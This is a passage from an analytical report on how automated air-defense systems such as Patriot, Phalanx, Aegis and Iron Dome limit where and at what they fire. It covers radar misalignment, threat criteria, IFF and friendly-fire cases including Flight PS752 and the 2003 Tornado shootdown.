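A defended area is the opposite of a no-fire volume, because a threat to it is a reason for the computer to fire. The 1997 manual advises placing a Patriot battery within 20 km of a place it must defend against ballistic missiles, or within 30 km if the threat is aircraft.

Iron Dome saves interceptors by not firing at rockets headed for open ground outside its defended areas. A simple rocket burns its fuel in the first seconds and then coasts, so its path after that depends on gravity, air resistance and wind. The radar measures the path, the computer extends it to the ground, and the system compares the predicted impact point with a map of the defended areas.

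Without air resistance, the prediction takes two lines:

time to impact = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) ÷ g

distance to impact = horizontal speed × time to impact

Here h is the rocket's height, v its upward speed and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 meters per second squared. A rocket 3,000 meters up, climbing at 200 meters per second and moving forward at 300 (invented figures), will land in 52 seconds, 15.7 km farther on. If the radar's measurement of forward speed is off by 3 meters per second, the predicted landing point moves by about 157 meters. The same error in upward speed moves it by about 150 meters.

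When the same rocket comes back down through 3,000 meters, it has under 12 seconds left, and each of those errors shifts the predicted impact point by only about 35 meters. Waiting therefore makes the prediction much more accurate, but the interceptor needs time to reach the rocket before it lands. A defense that decides early has to draw a wide margin around each town and intercept some rockets that would have missed it. Israel does not publish its map or margins, so outsiders cannot tell how it balances accuracy against time.

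The impact-point test reduces wasted interceptors more than it reduces danger. It assumes that the map is up to date, that nobody is standing in the open ground, and that the rocket will not steer. It doesn't help against false tracks, because a track with no rocket behind it can also have a predicted impact point in a town. In 2018, the threat criteria failed when gunfire triggered Iron Dome launches. The test also ignores aircraft between the launcher and the rocket.

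### Clearing the air over a base

That problem is hardest for land-based Phalanx guns, because the bases they defend are often full of helicopters and transport aircraft. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* describes how Army radars detect an incoming round and the control system then predicts its path, sounds the alarm, ranks the targets and cues the gun.

The land gun fires explosive rounds that self-destruct if they miss, so that they do not fall on the base or nearby houses. This limits where the rounds go, which sector and altitude limits do not do. But an aircraft closer than the self-destruct distance is still in danger. NavWeaps lists a flight time of 3.69 seconds to 2,000 meters for one type of round. A helicopter flying at 70 meters per second would cover about 260 meters in that time, or about 400 meters if the gun also fired for 2 seconds (the speed and firing time are invented).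 The air must therefore be clear well to the sides of the line of fire.

Mortar rounds arrive too quickly to call each pilot in turn, so the airspace has to be cleared mostly in advance. Under the U.S. Army's *Airspace Control* (2013), a ground unit does not own the air above it. The joint commander usually appoints one airspace control authority for the whole theater, who approves, changes or rejects requests for airspace. The manual lists eight types of measure for dividing up airspace, including air corridors and restricted operations zones. A restricted zone over a base would make it simpler to fire the gun, but the base's own aircraft have to land through that zone. The practical choices are to close part of the airspace for part of the time, or to forbid the gun to fire along the approach path and accept a gap in the defense there.

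Public accounts differ on who gives the final approval to fire. NavWeaps describes the C-RAM network as giving that approval. Soldiers have described an operator who gives it after checking that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Crews may have worked differently at different bases.

There is no public report of a land-based Phalanx hitting a friendly aircraft. That is encouraging for a gun that the Army first sent to Iraq in 2005, but to establish that it is safe around friendly aircraft, the Army would also have to show how often aircraft were near the line of fire when the guns were free to shoot. Defense Industry Daily reports that Taiwan dropped a plan to buy three of the systems in 2020 after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation test data existed.

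### When the system's north is wrong

A limit drawn on a map can be applied correctly only if the radar's orientation relative to north is known. A ship gets its heading continuously from its navigation equipment, but a mobile land unit has to find north again at each new site. Patriot crews traditionally did this with survey instruments, and by 1997 the Army was replacing that procedure with an automatic one based on satellite navigation. The 1997 manual keeps the instruments as a backup. It also says that a battery can move several times in 24 hours, so there can be several chances a day to introduce an error.

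An alignment error leaves a target's range, altitude and speed correct, but rotates the whole picture around the radar. The target appears to have slid along a circle whose radius R is its distance from the radar. If the error is an angle δ, the straight-line distance between the true and displayed positions is

displacement = 2R × sin(δ/2)

| Alignment error | Target at 10 km | Target at 50 km | Target at 100 km |
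|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.17 km | 0.87 km | 1.7 km |
| 5° | 0.87 km | 4.4 km | 8.7 km |
| 30° | 5.2 km | 26 km | 52 km |
| 105° | 16 km | 79 km | 159 km |

Small angular errors matter mostly at long range. If an aircraft is flying straight toward the battery down the middle of a corridor 5 km wide, an error of about 2.4 degrees is enough to put its track outside the corridor at 60 km, but at 20 km it takes an error of about 7 degrees.

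The error turns the target's course by the same angle. In the invented Aegis statement, automatic fire applied only to bearings from 180 to 360 degrees, the side facing a hostile coast. With an error of 105 degrees clockwise, an airliner at a true bearing of 130 degrees would appear at 235, inside the sector, even though the captain had chosen the right sector and the computer had applied it correctly. Conditions on altitude, speed, range and whether the track is closing on the radar would still work, but corridors, no-fire volumes and defended areas would be in the wrong place.

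A misaligned unit can still hit its target if the same radar tracks the target and guides the missile, because the same error affects both and cancels out. The unit can therefore test its launchers, follow aircraft smoothly and shoot accurately without anyone noticing that its map is wrong.

The simplest way to check a unit's tracks is to compare one with another radar's. If a neighboring radar shows the same aircraft 16 km from where the unit shows it, one of them is wrong. How closely the tracks must agree depends on how they will be used. Hawk crews could align their equipment well enough for their own battalion with a map or an aiming circle (a surveying instrument). According to the 1997 manual, this was too rough for sharing tracks with Patriot, so Patriot survey crews were to align the Hawk units.

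### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian Revolutionary Guards missile unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 a few minutes after it left Tehran's main airport, killing all 176 people on board. The unit used a Tor, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and was expecting retaliation. World of Aviation reports that Iran had raised its air defense alert at about 4:00 a.m. and that the military cleared the flight at 6:10.

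Iran's civil aviation organization published its first detailed account of the shootdown in July 2020. The air defense unit had recently moved, and WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) says that nobody realigned its radar afterward. According to the South China Morning Post's *Iran blames misaligned radar shooting down Ukrainian jet*, the organization blamed a human error in following the alignment procedure, which put the system off by 107 degrees and "initiated a hazard chain". The final report of March 2021 gave the error as 105 degrees.

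World of Aviation gives the airliner's true heading as 309 degrees, roughly northwest, and the heading the unit saw as 056, roughly northeast. The difference is exactly 107 degrees, and an error of that size moves a target 10 km from the radar by about 16 km. An aircraft climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that the personnel took it for a hostile aircraft or missile heading toward Tehran.

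A person fired the missiles, not an automatic mode. By Iran's account, the operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he launched without the order he needed. The first missile struck the airliner, and he then launched a second. Misalignment can explain why the track seemed to come from Iraq, but not why he fired without permission. The altitude and speed on his display would still have been correct.

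Canada lost citizens on the flight, and its government's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* judges Iran's final report incomplete and well short of a credible account. Missile experts consulted by the Canadian team thought an operator could conceivably introduce a 105-degree error, but they had reservations. The team also questioned the operator's training and supervision. It objected that Iran had looked for military failings only in the operator's conduct, although the command above him may have been overloaded with messages.

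The evidence for the misalignment comes largely from Iran, which was investigating its own armed forces. Canada's investigators did not examine the unit. The reported numbers are consistent with each other, but they would also be consistent if someone had worked backward from a false heading. The network failure is better established. The airport and the air defense coordination center both knew about the flight because they had cleared it. A single shared track would have exposed the error. If the link for sharing tracks was down, nobody else could check the map the unit was relying on.

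### Where the rounds go

Missiles can usually destroy themselves after a miss, but the naval Phalanx fires solid metal rounds that keep going until they hit something or fall into the sea. NavWeaps gives their range as 5,500 meters at an elevation of 45 degrees, nearly four times the gun's effective range, so they can reach almost 14 times the area in which the gun can reliably hit a target. At 3,000 rounds a minute, a two-second burst fires 100 rounds.

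Three accidents with naval Phalanx guns are well known, although the usual accounts are short and leave out the settings.

In October 1989, the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired at a target drone in an exercise off the U.S. East Coast. The gun hit the drone and then engaged it again as it fell toward the water. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding another sailor. The drone was a valid target in a permitted location, but the Iwo Jima was beyond it. A rule based only on the target could not have prevented the shot.

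In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at allied ships off Kuwait. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that create false radar targets. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, set to pick targets by itself, fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit Missouri, which was two to three miles (about 3 to 5 km) away, well beyond the gun's effective range but within reach of its rounds. Nobody was killed. Better threat criteria might have prevented the shot because the target was false, but a real missile in the same place would also have drawn fire toward Missouri.

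In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a U.S. Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice in the Pacific. The gun had tracked the aircraft rather than the target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Distance was supposed to protect the crew, but the investigation found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

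A blocked arc around each nearby ship could have addressed the first two accidents, but each arc would have to move with the ship it protects. In an invented example, a ship 180 meters long is 3 km away and the captain wants a margin of 200 meters at each end, so the arc is about 11 degrees wide. If the other ship crosses the line of sight at 10 meters per second, its bearing changes by about 11 degrees in one minute, and an arc entered by hand would be useless within that time. The computer would have to update the arc from the defending ship's track of the other ship. Four such arcs would block about 44 degrees of the horizon, and that part of the defense would not stop a missile flying in over one of the protected ships.

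Self-destructing rounds solve more of the problem on land, but the Navy uses solid rounds to punch through a missile in the last seconds before it hits the ship.

### How far the geometry held

| Accident | Kind of error | What the geometric limit did | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752, 2020 | Alignment | Placed a departing airliner on an attack route | Comparing one track with another radar |
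| El Paso and Iwo Jima, 1989 | Stray rounds | Allowed fire at a proper target | A blocked arc that follows nearby ships |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Stray rounds, after a false target | Allowed fire at a decoy | The same arc, or better threat criteria |
| Yugiri and the A-6, 1996 | Setting, in the timing of the order | Did not yet protect the aircraft | Waiting until the aircraft was out of range |

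There is no sign in public accounts that a computer fired outside a sector, range or altitude limit set by its crew. The calculation that checks a position against a boundary seems to be reliable. The failures involved an incorrect position, a gun released at the wrong moment, or the assumption that any shot at a safe target was safe.

Four accidents are too few to show which kind of error is most common, and they probably underrepresent errors in setting the limits. Investigations reveal a wrong alignment or holes in a ship, but a corridor entered 3.7 km out of place may do no harm for weeks and then be erased when the crew loads the next map. There is even less evidence of limits that worked, since no government publishes a count of the aircraft that flew through a closed sector and were not fired on.

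## Threat criteria and threat libraries

Threat criteria are the tests that separate an attack from other tracks within the permitted sector, range and altitude, such as an airliner, a falling drone or a returning friendly jet. The computer compares a track's motion, and sometimes the strength of its echo, with a threat library, which stores descriptions of how enemy weapons behave. A match means only that the object is moving as a threat would, which friendly aircraft sometimes do too.

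### What a radar can test

Speed is the simplest test. A short-range ballistic missile often falls at more than 1,000 meters per second, much faster than friendly aircraft normally fly, so a high minimum speed separates the two well. Speed does not reliably distinguish a sea-skimming missile from a fighter, because both can fly at 300 meters per second.

To test for a closing course, the computer works out how far from the ship the track would pass if it flew straight on:

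miss distance = range × sin(angle between the track's course and the line to the ship)

The invented Aegis statement accepted any course within 10 degrees of straight toward the ship. For a track 15 km away, that allows a miss distance of up to 2.6 km, and for one 5 km away, up to 0.9 km. But missiles can turn. In the time t before it arrives, a missile can shift its path sideways by about

sideways reach = ½ × sideways acceleration × t²

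Suppose a track is on course to pass 800 meters from the ship, and the designers assume that a missile can accelerate sideways at 20 meters per second squared (both figures are invented). When the track is ten seconds away, a missile could still shift 1,000 meters sideways and hit the ship, so the track counts as a threat. With five seconds left it could shift only 250 meters, so the track no longer counts as one.

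Two tests use height. The dive angle is the steepness of the descent. For an object flying in a straight line at the radar, it follows from

tan(dive angle) = height ÷ distance along the ground

The altitude profile is the record of height over time. A sea-skimming missile stays a few meters above the water, and an airliner cruises at about 10,000 meters. When a ballistic missile coasts above most of the air, gravity reduces its upward speed by 9.81 meters per second every second, a pattern few aircraft follow for long.

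Radar size, or cross-section, measures how much of the radar's energy an object reflects back. The echo's strength is proportional to cross-section ÷ range⁴, so an object with a tenth of the cross-section returns an equally strong echo at 56 percent of the distance. Because the radar also measures range, the computer can calculate the cross-section from the echo. A missile usually has a much smaller cross-section than a fighter, but a fighter's cross-section can vary by a large factor as it turns and may be small from the front. Averaging over many echoes gives a more reliable measurement but takes time.

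### Phalanx: a few tests of motion

The Phalanx computer checks only whether an object is getting closer, whether it is heading for the ship or could still turn to hit it, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum. Operators can adjust both speed limits within bounds the designers set. The gun does not use IFF, so a friendly aircraft that meets the criteria is treated as a target.

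The threat criteria are the same in automatic and manual mode. In automatic mode, the gun fires at an object that meets them, while in manual mode, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, the operator fires after the system has judged the object a threat and recommended it.

The criteria also do not separate missiles from aircraft. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists high-speed aircraft alongside anti-ship missiles as targets that the gun engages automatically. This is reasonable for a last line of defense, because anything fast that is about to hit the ship is dangerous and radar measures motion well.

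These tests fail when something harmless moves like a threat. After the El Paso's gun hit its target drone in 1989, it engaged the falling drone again, presumably because the drone was still moving fast and getting closer. The Jarrett's shot at chaff in 1991 is harder to explain. Chaff slows almost at once and drifts with the wind, so a useful minimum speed should have excluded it, but the usual accounts do not give the limits the crew had set.

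A minimum target speed is not always a substitute for keeping a gun out of automatic mode. In May 1987, two Iraqi Exocet missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* reports that the captain had kept the ship's Phalanx gun in manual mode so that it would not fire on friendly aircraft or ships. Industry sources told the Associated Press that a crew could program the gun, in any mode, to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket. But Exocets fly a little below the speed of sound, as many fighters do, so a minimum speed high enough to exclude every fighter would have excluded the Exocets too.

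### Patriot: sorting tracks by kind

Patriot has to do more than test whether an object is moving toward the battery, because its crews follow different rules for different kinds of object. Its computer sorts tracks into aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of a British board of inquiry, the computer recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply.

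That last item blurs the line between classification and identification. Missiles don't carry IFF equipment, so a missing reply is fair evidence that a track is a missile. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter loses two protections, because the computer doesn't label it a friend and has one less reason to label it an aircraft.

In the 2003 Iraq war, the label almost amounted to permission to fire. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, describes Patriot's role there as follows:

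| Label | Patriot's role in Iraq in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | Main mission |
| Anti-radiation missile | Self-defense |
| Aircraft | None assigned |

An allied aircraft that the computer correctly labeled an aircraft was therefore fairly safe, even if the crew could not tell whose it was. Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, both of which the computer had mislabeled. It classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting the system to its operators. Tests before the war had shown that the computer made such errors.

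### Any missile in the world, or the local enemy's

A threat library can cover every weapon that might exist anywhere, or only those the local enemy is thought to have. In an Aegis doctrine statement, each added condition shrinks the set of tracks covered. Adding a missile to a library does the opposite, because a track needs to match only one description. Here is an invented library of three anti-radiation missiles:

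| Missile | Speed | Dive angle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 250–400 m/s | 3–15° |
| B | 600–900 m/s | 10–40° |
| C | 400–700 m/s | 5–25° |

A friendly jet returning to base at 260 meters per second and descending at 5 degrees matches the library's description of missile A. If the local enemy has only missile B, deleting the other two descriptions protects the jet without weakening the defense. Storing only one wide range for speed (250 to 900 meters per second) and one for descent angle (3 to 40 degrees) would put more friendly jets at risk. A jet diving at 30 degrees and 300 meters per second would fit those ranges, although it matches none of the three missiles.

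The local library is dangerous if the intelligence behind it is wrong. The enemy may have secretly bought missile A, or modified missile B to fly more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting A from the library lowers the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down in a campaign from 1 to 0.1, but that an enemy who has A would destroy three batteries with it. If a battery and an aircraft count equally, deleting A is worthwhile only if the chance that the enemy has it is below 30 percent (0.9 ÷ 3 = 0.3). If losing a battery, and the protection it gives to the troops behind it, counts as much as losing ten aircraft, the chance must be below 3 percent. Few intelligence services could be that certain about a foreign arsenal, so a cautious army has reason to keep the library broad.

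The Ministry of Defence records that Patriot's criteria were very broad because they had to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile found around the world. The British board thought the U.S. Army should have made them much tighter and based them on the known threat from Iraq. According to McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), the criteria were likely broad because the Army stations Patriot units around the world, and the same system has to recognize missiles that fly in many different ways. McCarthy recommends fitting the criteria to each theater. Aegis crews already do something similar when they rewrite their doctrine statements before a deployment.

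### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A U.S. Army Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles to protect ground troops. McCarthy places it near Camp Doha, an American base. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery had shot down an Iraqi missile the day before and that its crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks.

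The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery had no data link to its battalion headquarters and could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. The crew could see little beyond what their own radar detected.

The second Tornado's pilot had just begun to descend toward the base when the computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The crew's display showed it coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply, which the board attributed to a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The crew fired, and the interceptor struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet (about 5,470 meters), killing both men on board instantly.

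The Ministry of Defence says the aircraft met the criteria as it descended. An aircraft descending toward an air base is likely to look threatening to a battery near the base or along the route, because it is losing height and getting closer at the same time. FlightGlobal gives the range of the engagement as 25 km. From that distance and height, a missile aimed straight at the radar would have had to dive at about 12 degrees. An aircraft descending at 3 degrees, the usual slope for an airliner's final approach, would have passed about 4 km above the battery.

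The public accounts give neither the Tornado's angle nor the angles the computer accepted, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they matched. A tighter library might have tested for a closer match. A worldwide library has trouble using such a test, because some anti-radiation missiles cruise or climb before they dive and do not point at the radar for part of their flight.

The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire at anti-radiation missiles to protect itself. The board found that the crew had followed these rules, and U.S. Central Command judged that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defence". A self-defense rule is an exception to most other limits, since a unit under attack cannot wait for permission. Here the computer's label was enough to trigger the exception, and the crew was the only remaining check. The board concluded that the rules were not robust enough to prevent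 a battery from engaging a friendly aircraft misclassified in this way.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute, and FlightGlobal at less than one. Hawley gives less than 10 seconds, in a passing remark about how short such decisions are. The ministry's board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses, so its figure is probably better than Hawley's, although the two could be counting from different moments.

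If the crew had a minute, they could have waited for part of it. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. At illustrative speeds, a missile traveling 700 meters per second would cover 25 km in 36 seconds, and an aircraft traveling 250 meters per second would take 100 seconds. The published accounts do not give the Tornado's speed, but if it was flying at a typical speed for a jet, the battery could have held fire for a while even if the object had been a missile. One possible safeguard is to require a track to keep the same classification for a set number of seconds before anyone fires, with a longer wait for slower tracks.

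According to the board, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board found the crew fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats, as the threat library did, rather than on Iraq's or on recognizing false alarms.

The board thought the isolated crew would probably have identified the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF if it had had a wider air picture. McCarthy adds that the radio relay was too slow to settle the aircraft's identity in the time available. To help, better equipment would have had to put other radars' tracks on the crew's display before the alarm.

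The Tornado's route also contributed to the shootdown. Its crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. The board found that the aircraft might have taken a different route if the planners had considered the positions of the Patriot batteries and the likely arcs of their missiles. Comparing the published descent with the anti-radiation missile criteria might have revealed the conflict before any crew flew the descent.

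The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them. Caplin (2004), then a junior defense minister, named three of them to Parliament: the IFF failure, the wide classification criteria and the rules of engagement. The board made twelve recommendations, and the five in the public summary do not include narrowing the criteria. Because Patriot belonged to the U.S. Army, the board could only send its full report to the American investigators and ask British liaison officers to follow up. A senior RAF source quoted in FlightGlobal described the targeting as so generic that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria".

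### Two wrong engagements beside nine right ones

Hawley counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18 percent, were mistaken engagements of the Tornado and the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board also counts nine enemy missiles, compared with about 41,000 coalition sorties (flights by a single aircraft), or more than 4,000 sorties per missile.

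The expected number of wrong engagements is

friendly sorties × chance per sortie of a misclassification that leads to fire

A chance of one in 20,500 per sortie, over 41,000 sorties, gives two wrong engagements, which is the actual number. That error rate is low, and the rate per observation is lower still. The Board counts about 60 Patriot fire units and puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every unit had observed every sortie once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and fewer than one in a million would have led to a wrong engagement. But the enemy fired only nine missiles for the system to identify correctly.

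The table applies the same error rate, one in 20,500 sorties, to a real war in the first row and to hypothetical wars in the others. It assumes that the defense engages every enemy missile.

| Friendly sorties | Enemy missiles | Wrong engagements expected | Share of all engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 41,000 | 90 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 41,000 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 4,100 | 900 | 0.2 | 0.02% |

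In the last row, a crew that trusts the label is wrong in about one engagement in 4,500, and criteria loose enough to catch every missile seem reasonable. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust its software, as a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the same design had to work among many friendly aircraft.

The first three rows are equally dangerous for friendly pilots, since two aircraft are lost in each. The share of wrong engagements falls only because the enemy fires more missiles. The 18 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of the criteria. If Iraq had fired only two missiles, the figure would have been 50 percent with the same software and crews. The figure does measure how much a crew should trust an alarm, which matters most to the person deciding whether to fire.

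The crew facing the Tornado had even less reason to believe the anti-radiation missile label. All nine correct engagements were of ballistic missiles, so by Hawley's count the Tornado was the only object labeled an anti-radiation missile that American units engaged. The Board's public summary mentions no Iraqi anti-radiation missile, and the only attack on a Patriot battery it reports came from an American aircraft. FlightGlobal identifies the aircraft as an F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar on 25 March after the battery had targeted it. The crew could not have known this on the third day of the war. But with an estimate made beforehand of how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to fire, they could have judged how skeptical to be.

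Two events are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one in 5,700 sorties to one in 170,000. Even if the true rate was exactly one in 20,500, the same criteria had about a 14 percent chance of producing no wrong engagements during the war. Many sorties presumably never came near a battery, so the risk to an aircraft descending toward one must have been well above the average.

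After the war, the Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Army revised Patriot's software, but Hawley reports that a later test of the new version still produced too many fratricides and conditions likely to cause them. These conditions included dropped tracks and lost network connections, which narrower threat criteria would not fix.

### Iron Dome and the machine guns

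In March 2018, Iron Dome launched interceptors near the Gaza Strip when no rockets were in the air. The system had reacted to machine-gun fire from a Hamas military exercise. The Israeli military attributed the launches to the system's sensitivity.

Like a short-range rocket, a bullet is fast, coasts without power, and follows a path that the computer can extend to the ground. The system does not fire at rockets headed for open ground, but this test does not rule out a bullet whose predicted impact point is in a defended area. The clearest difference is how large the two appear on radar, since a heavy machine-gun bullet is a few centimeters long and a rocket may be longer than a person. Sensitivity here means how weak an echo and how few detections the computer accepts before it treats an object as a rocket.

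A high setting saves time. Residents closest to Gaza have about 15 seconds to reach shelter, so waiting for two more detections, at a hypothetical rate of one per second, would use more than an eighth of the warning. A high setting also catches small rockets and mortar rounds that a stricter one might miss. It causes few problems when the only small, fast objects in the air are weapons aimed at Israeli towns, but during the exercise there were many others.

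The error wasted interceptors but did not bring down an aircraft. As in the Tornado case, an unusual number of harmless objects fitted a broad criterion. Israel could correct the error by changing a setting, but it would then react later to real rockets. The setting is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far the military moved it before or after the exercise.

### Slow drones and the minimum speed

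A minimum speed keeps birds, drifting chaff, helicopters and light aircraft out of the engagement envelope. It also excludes propeller-driven attack drones, which fly at about 50 meters per second, slower than many light aircraft. Separately, many radars discard echoes with little radial speed to remove clutter, so a slow drone flying across the line of sight may never become a track.

Such drones have become common weapons. Since late 2023, Houthi forces in Yemen have attacked ships in the Red Sea with both drones and missiles. In January 2024, the Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. The Navy bought the gun to stop fast targets like that one, so the interception is little evidence of how the gun's criteria apply to drones.

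In July 2024, a Houthi drone reached Tel Aviv and killed a man. The Israeli military blamed human error, saying that its air defenses had detected the drone but had not classified it as a threat. A minimum-speed rule could also leave a detected drone unengaged, but nothing in the Israeli explanation suggests that a speed setting was responsible. In Ukraine, Russia has added jet-powered drones at least twice as fast as its propeller-driven ones, so a single description of a drone now has to cover a wide range of speeds.

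A separate description for drones, with its own speed band, altitude, radar size and area, is better than lowering the minimum for every target. As the Aegis example showed, a lower minimum would also include helicopters and light aircraft. A captain could apply the drone description over open sea, where light aircraft are rare, and switch it off near a coast.

The U.S. Navy took another approach with Phalanx. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* reports that the current version has an infrared sensor that can detect small boats and low, slow or hovering aircraft, and lets an operator look at a target before firing. The Navy ties automatic engagement to missiles and high-speed aircraft, and lists the sensor separately for dealing with other threats. The Navy's public description does not make clear whether the computer may also fire at slow objects on its own.

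Leaving slow targets to human crews works while there are few of them. As an invented example, suppose a crew needs 20 seconds to examine and engage each drone, and all the drones arrive together at 50 meters per second. If the radar detects them at 15 km, the crew has 300 seconds and can deal with 15. If the drones' small radar signature delays detection until 5 km, the crew has 100 seconds and can deal with 5. Automatic fire against slow objects is most attractive in a mass attack, which is also when a crew has no time to check whether one of the tracks is a helicopter.

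### Machine-learned classification

All the criteria described so far are ranges that a person wrote down. A machine-learned classifier would derive a test from thousands of recorded tracks. No official public source from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe such a classifier in the firing decision of Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot or Iron Dome, though classified systems may differ.

*Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, a 2023 Naval Postgraduate School paper by Johnson, Green and colleagues, describes the Navy as still studying the use of AI in engagements. It divides an engagement into 28 functions, including classifying a target, identifying it and checking the rules of engagement, and scores how well eight AI methods might suit each. The scores rest partly on the team's own judgment, and the aim is to support human decision-makers, not necessarily to replace them. Hawley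 recalls that Patriot's developers, working before the current methods existed, also looked to AI, among other technical remedies, to make the system's automation more reliable, but that misclassification remained a problem.

A learned classifier could combine many weak clues that are hard to write as ranges, such as small changes in echo strength as an aircraft turns. Somebody would still have to choose the classifier score at which the system may fire, so the trade-off between false engagements and missed threats would remain. A captain can read a doctrine statement and predict its result for a given track, but could not do this with a classifier. There would be many recordings of friendly flights to train on but few of enemy missiles in combat, especially new types.

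Proving that a classifier had reduced wrong engagements would take a long time. If it cut the 2003 error rate tenfold, to one in 205,000 sorties, the Army would expect 0.2 wrong engagements in a war of the same size. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate was that low would require about 615,000 friendly sorties without an error, 15 times as many as the coalition flew in Iraq. Replaying recorded flights could supply many of them, if the recordings included enough aircraft with broken IFF descending toward a battery.

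## Identification of friends and civil aircraft

The British Tornado flew like an anti-radiation missile, and the defense never received an IFF reply, the one signal that could have cleared it. When a friendly jet moves like an attacker, its safety depends on identification. Radar cannot directly measure whose side an aircraft is on, so this information has to come from the aircraft or other units, or be inferred from the aircraft's behavior.

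### The coded question and its reply

An IFF exchange needs equipment at both ends: an interrogator beside the radar, and a transponder on the aircraft, which is a radio that answers certain questions automatically. The interrogator sends a short burst of pulses toward the track at 1030 MHz. The transponder recognizes the type of question from the pattern of pulses and replies at 1090 MHz. The interrogator times the reply and notes which way its antenna was pointing, which gives the position of whatever answered:

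range = speed of light × (time until the reply − transponder's fixed delay) ÷ 2

The computer then looks for a track at that position and attaches the reply to it. The exchange takes almost no time, since a radio signal travels 100 km and back in two-thirds of a millisecond, but matching the reply to the right track is harder. An antenna beam 3 degrees wide (an invented figure) is about 5 km across at 100 km, and any aircraft inside it could have answered. An ordinary reply lasts about 20 microseconds, so replies from two aircraft in the beam can overlap and become unreadable if their ranges differ by less than about 3 km.

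The question comes in several types, called modes.

| Mode | Who uses it | What the reply contains | Can an enemy fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Military | A short number for the mission or the aircraft | Easily |
| 3/A | Military and civil | A four-digit code that air traffic controllers assign | Easily |
| C | Military and civil | Altitude | Easily |
| S | Mainly civil | The aircraft's permanent address and other data | Easily |
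| 4 | Military | Proof that the transponder holds a secret key | With difficulty |
| 5 | Military | The same proof with stronger encryption, and optionally identity and position | With greater difficulty |

In Mode 4, the interrogator sends a signal encrypted with a secret key that changes on a schedule. A transponder with the same key can decrypt the signal and work out exactly when to reply, while one without the key has to guess. If there were 16 possible reply times (an illustrative figure), an enemy's chance of guessing right would be 1 in 16, and the chance of doing so four times in a row would be 1 in 65,536.

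The United States and its NATO allies planned to replace Mode 4 with Mode 5 by about 2020. Mode 5 spreads its signal over a wider band, which makes it harder to jam or intercept. It also varies the delay before each reply, so replies from neighboring aircraft overlap less often. The second level of Mode 5 also lets an aircraft report its own position.

Airliners do not carry the cryptographic keys that military aircraft use to identify themselves. Their transponder codes help controllers track them but are weak evidence to an air defense crew that an aircraft is civilian, because a bomber can transmit an airliner's code.

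### Why silence proves little

A valid coded reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The aircraft may be civil. Its transponder may have failed or hold an expired key, or the pilot may have switched it off over enemy territory to avoid revealing the aircraft's position. The aircraft's own wing can block the antenna in a turn. On the defender's side, the interrogator can break down or the computer can attach the reply to the wrong track.

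Some of these causes pass within seconds, while others last the whole flight. If a share f of friendly aircraft have a lasting fault, and each query to the rest fails with probability p for some passing reason, then after n queries

share of friendly aircraft still silent = f + (1 − f) × pⁿ

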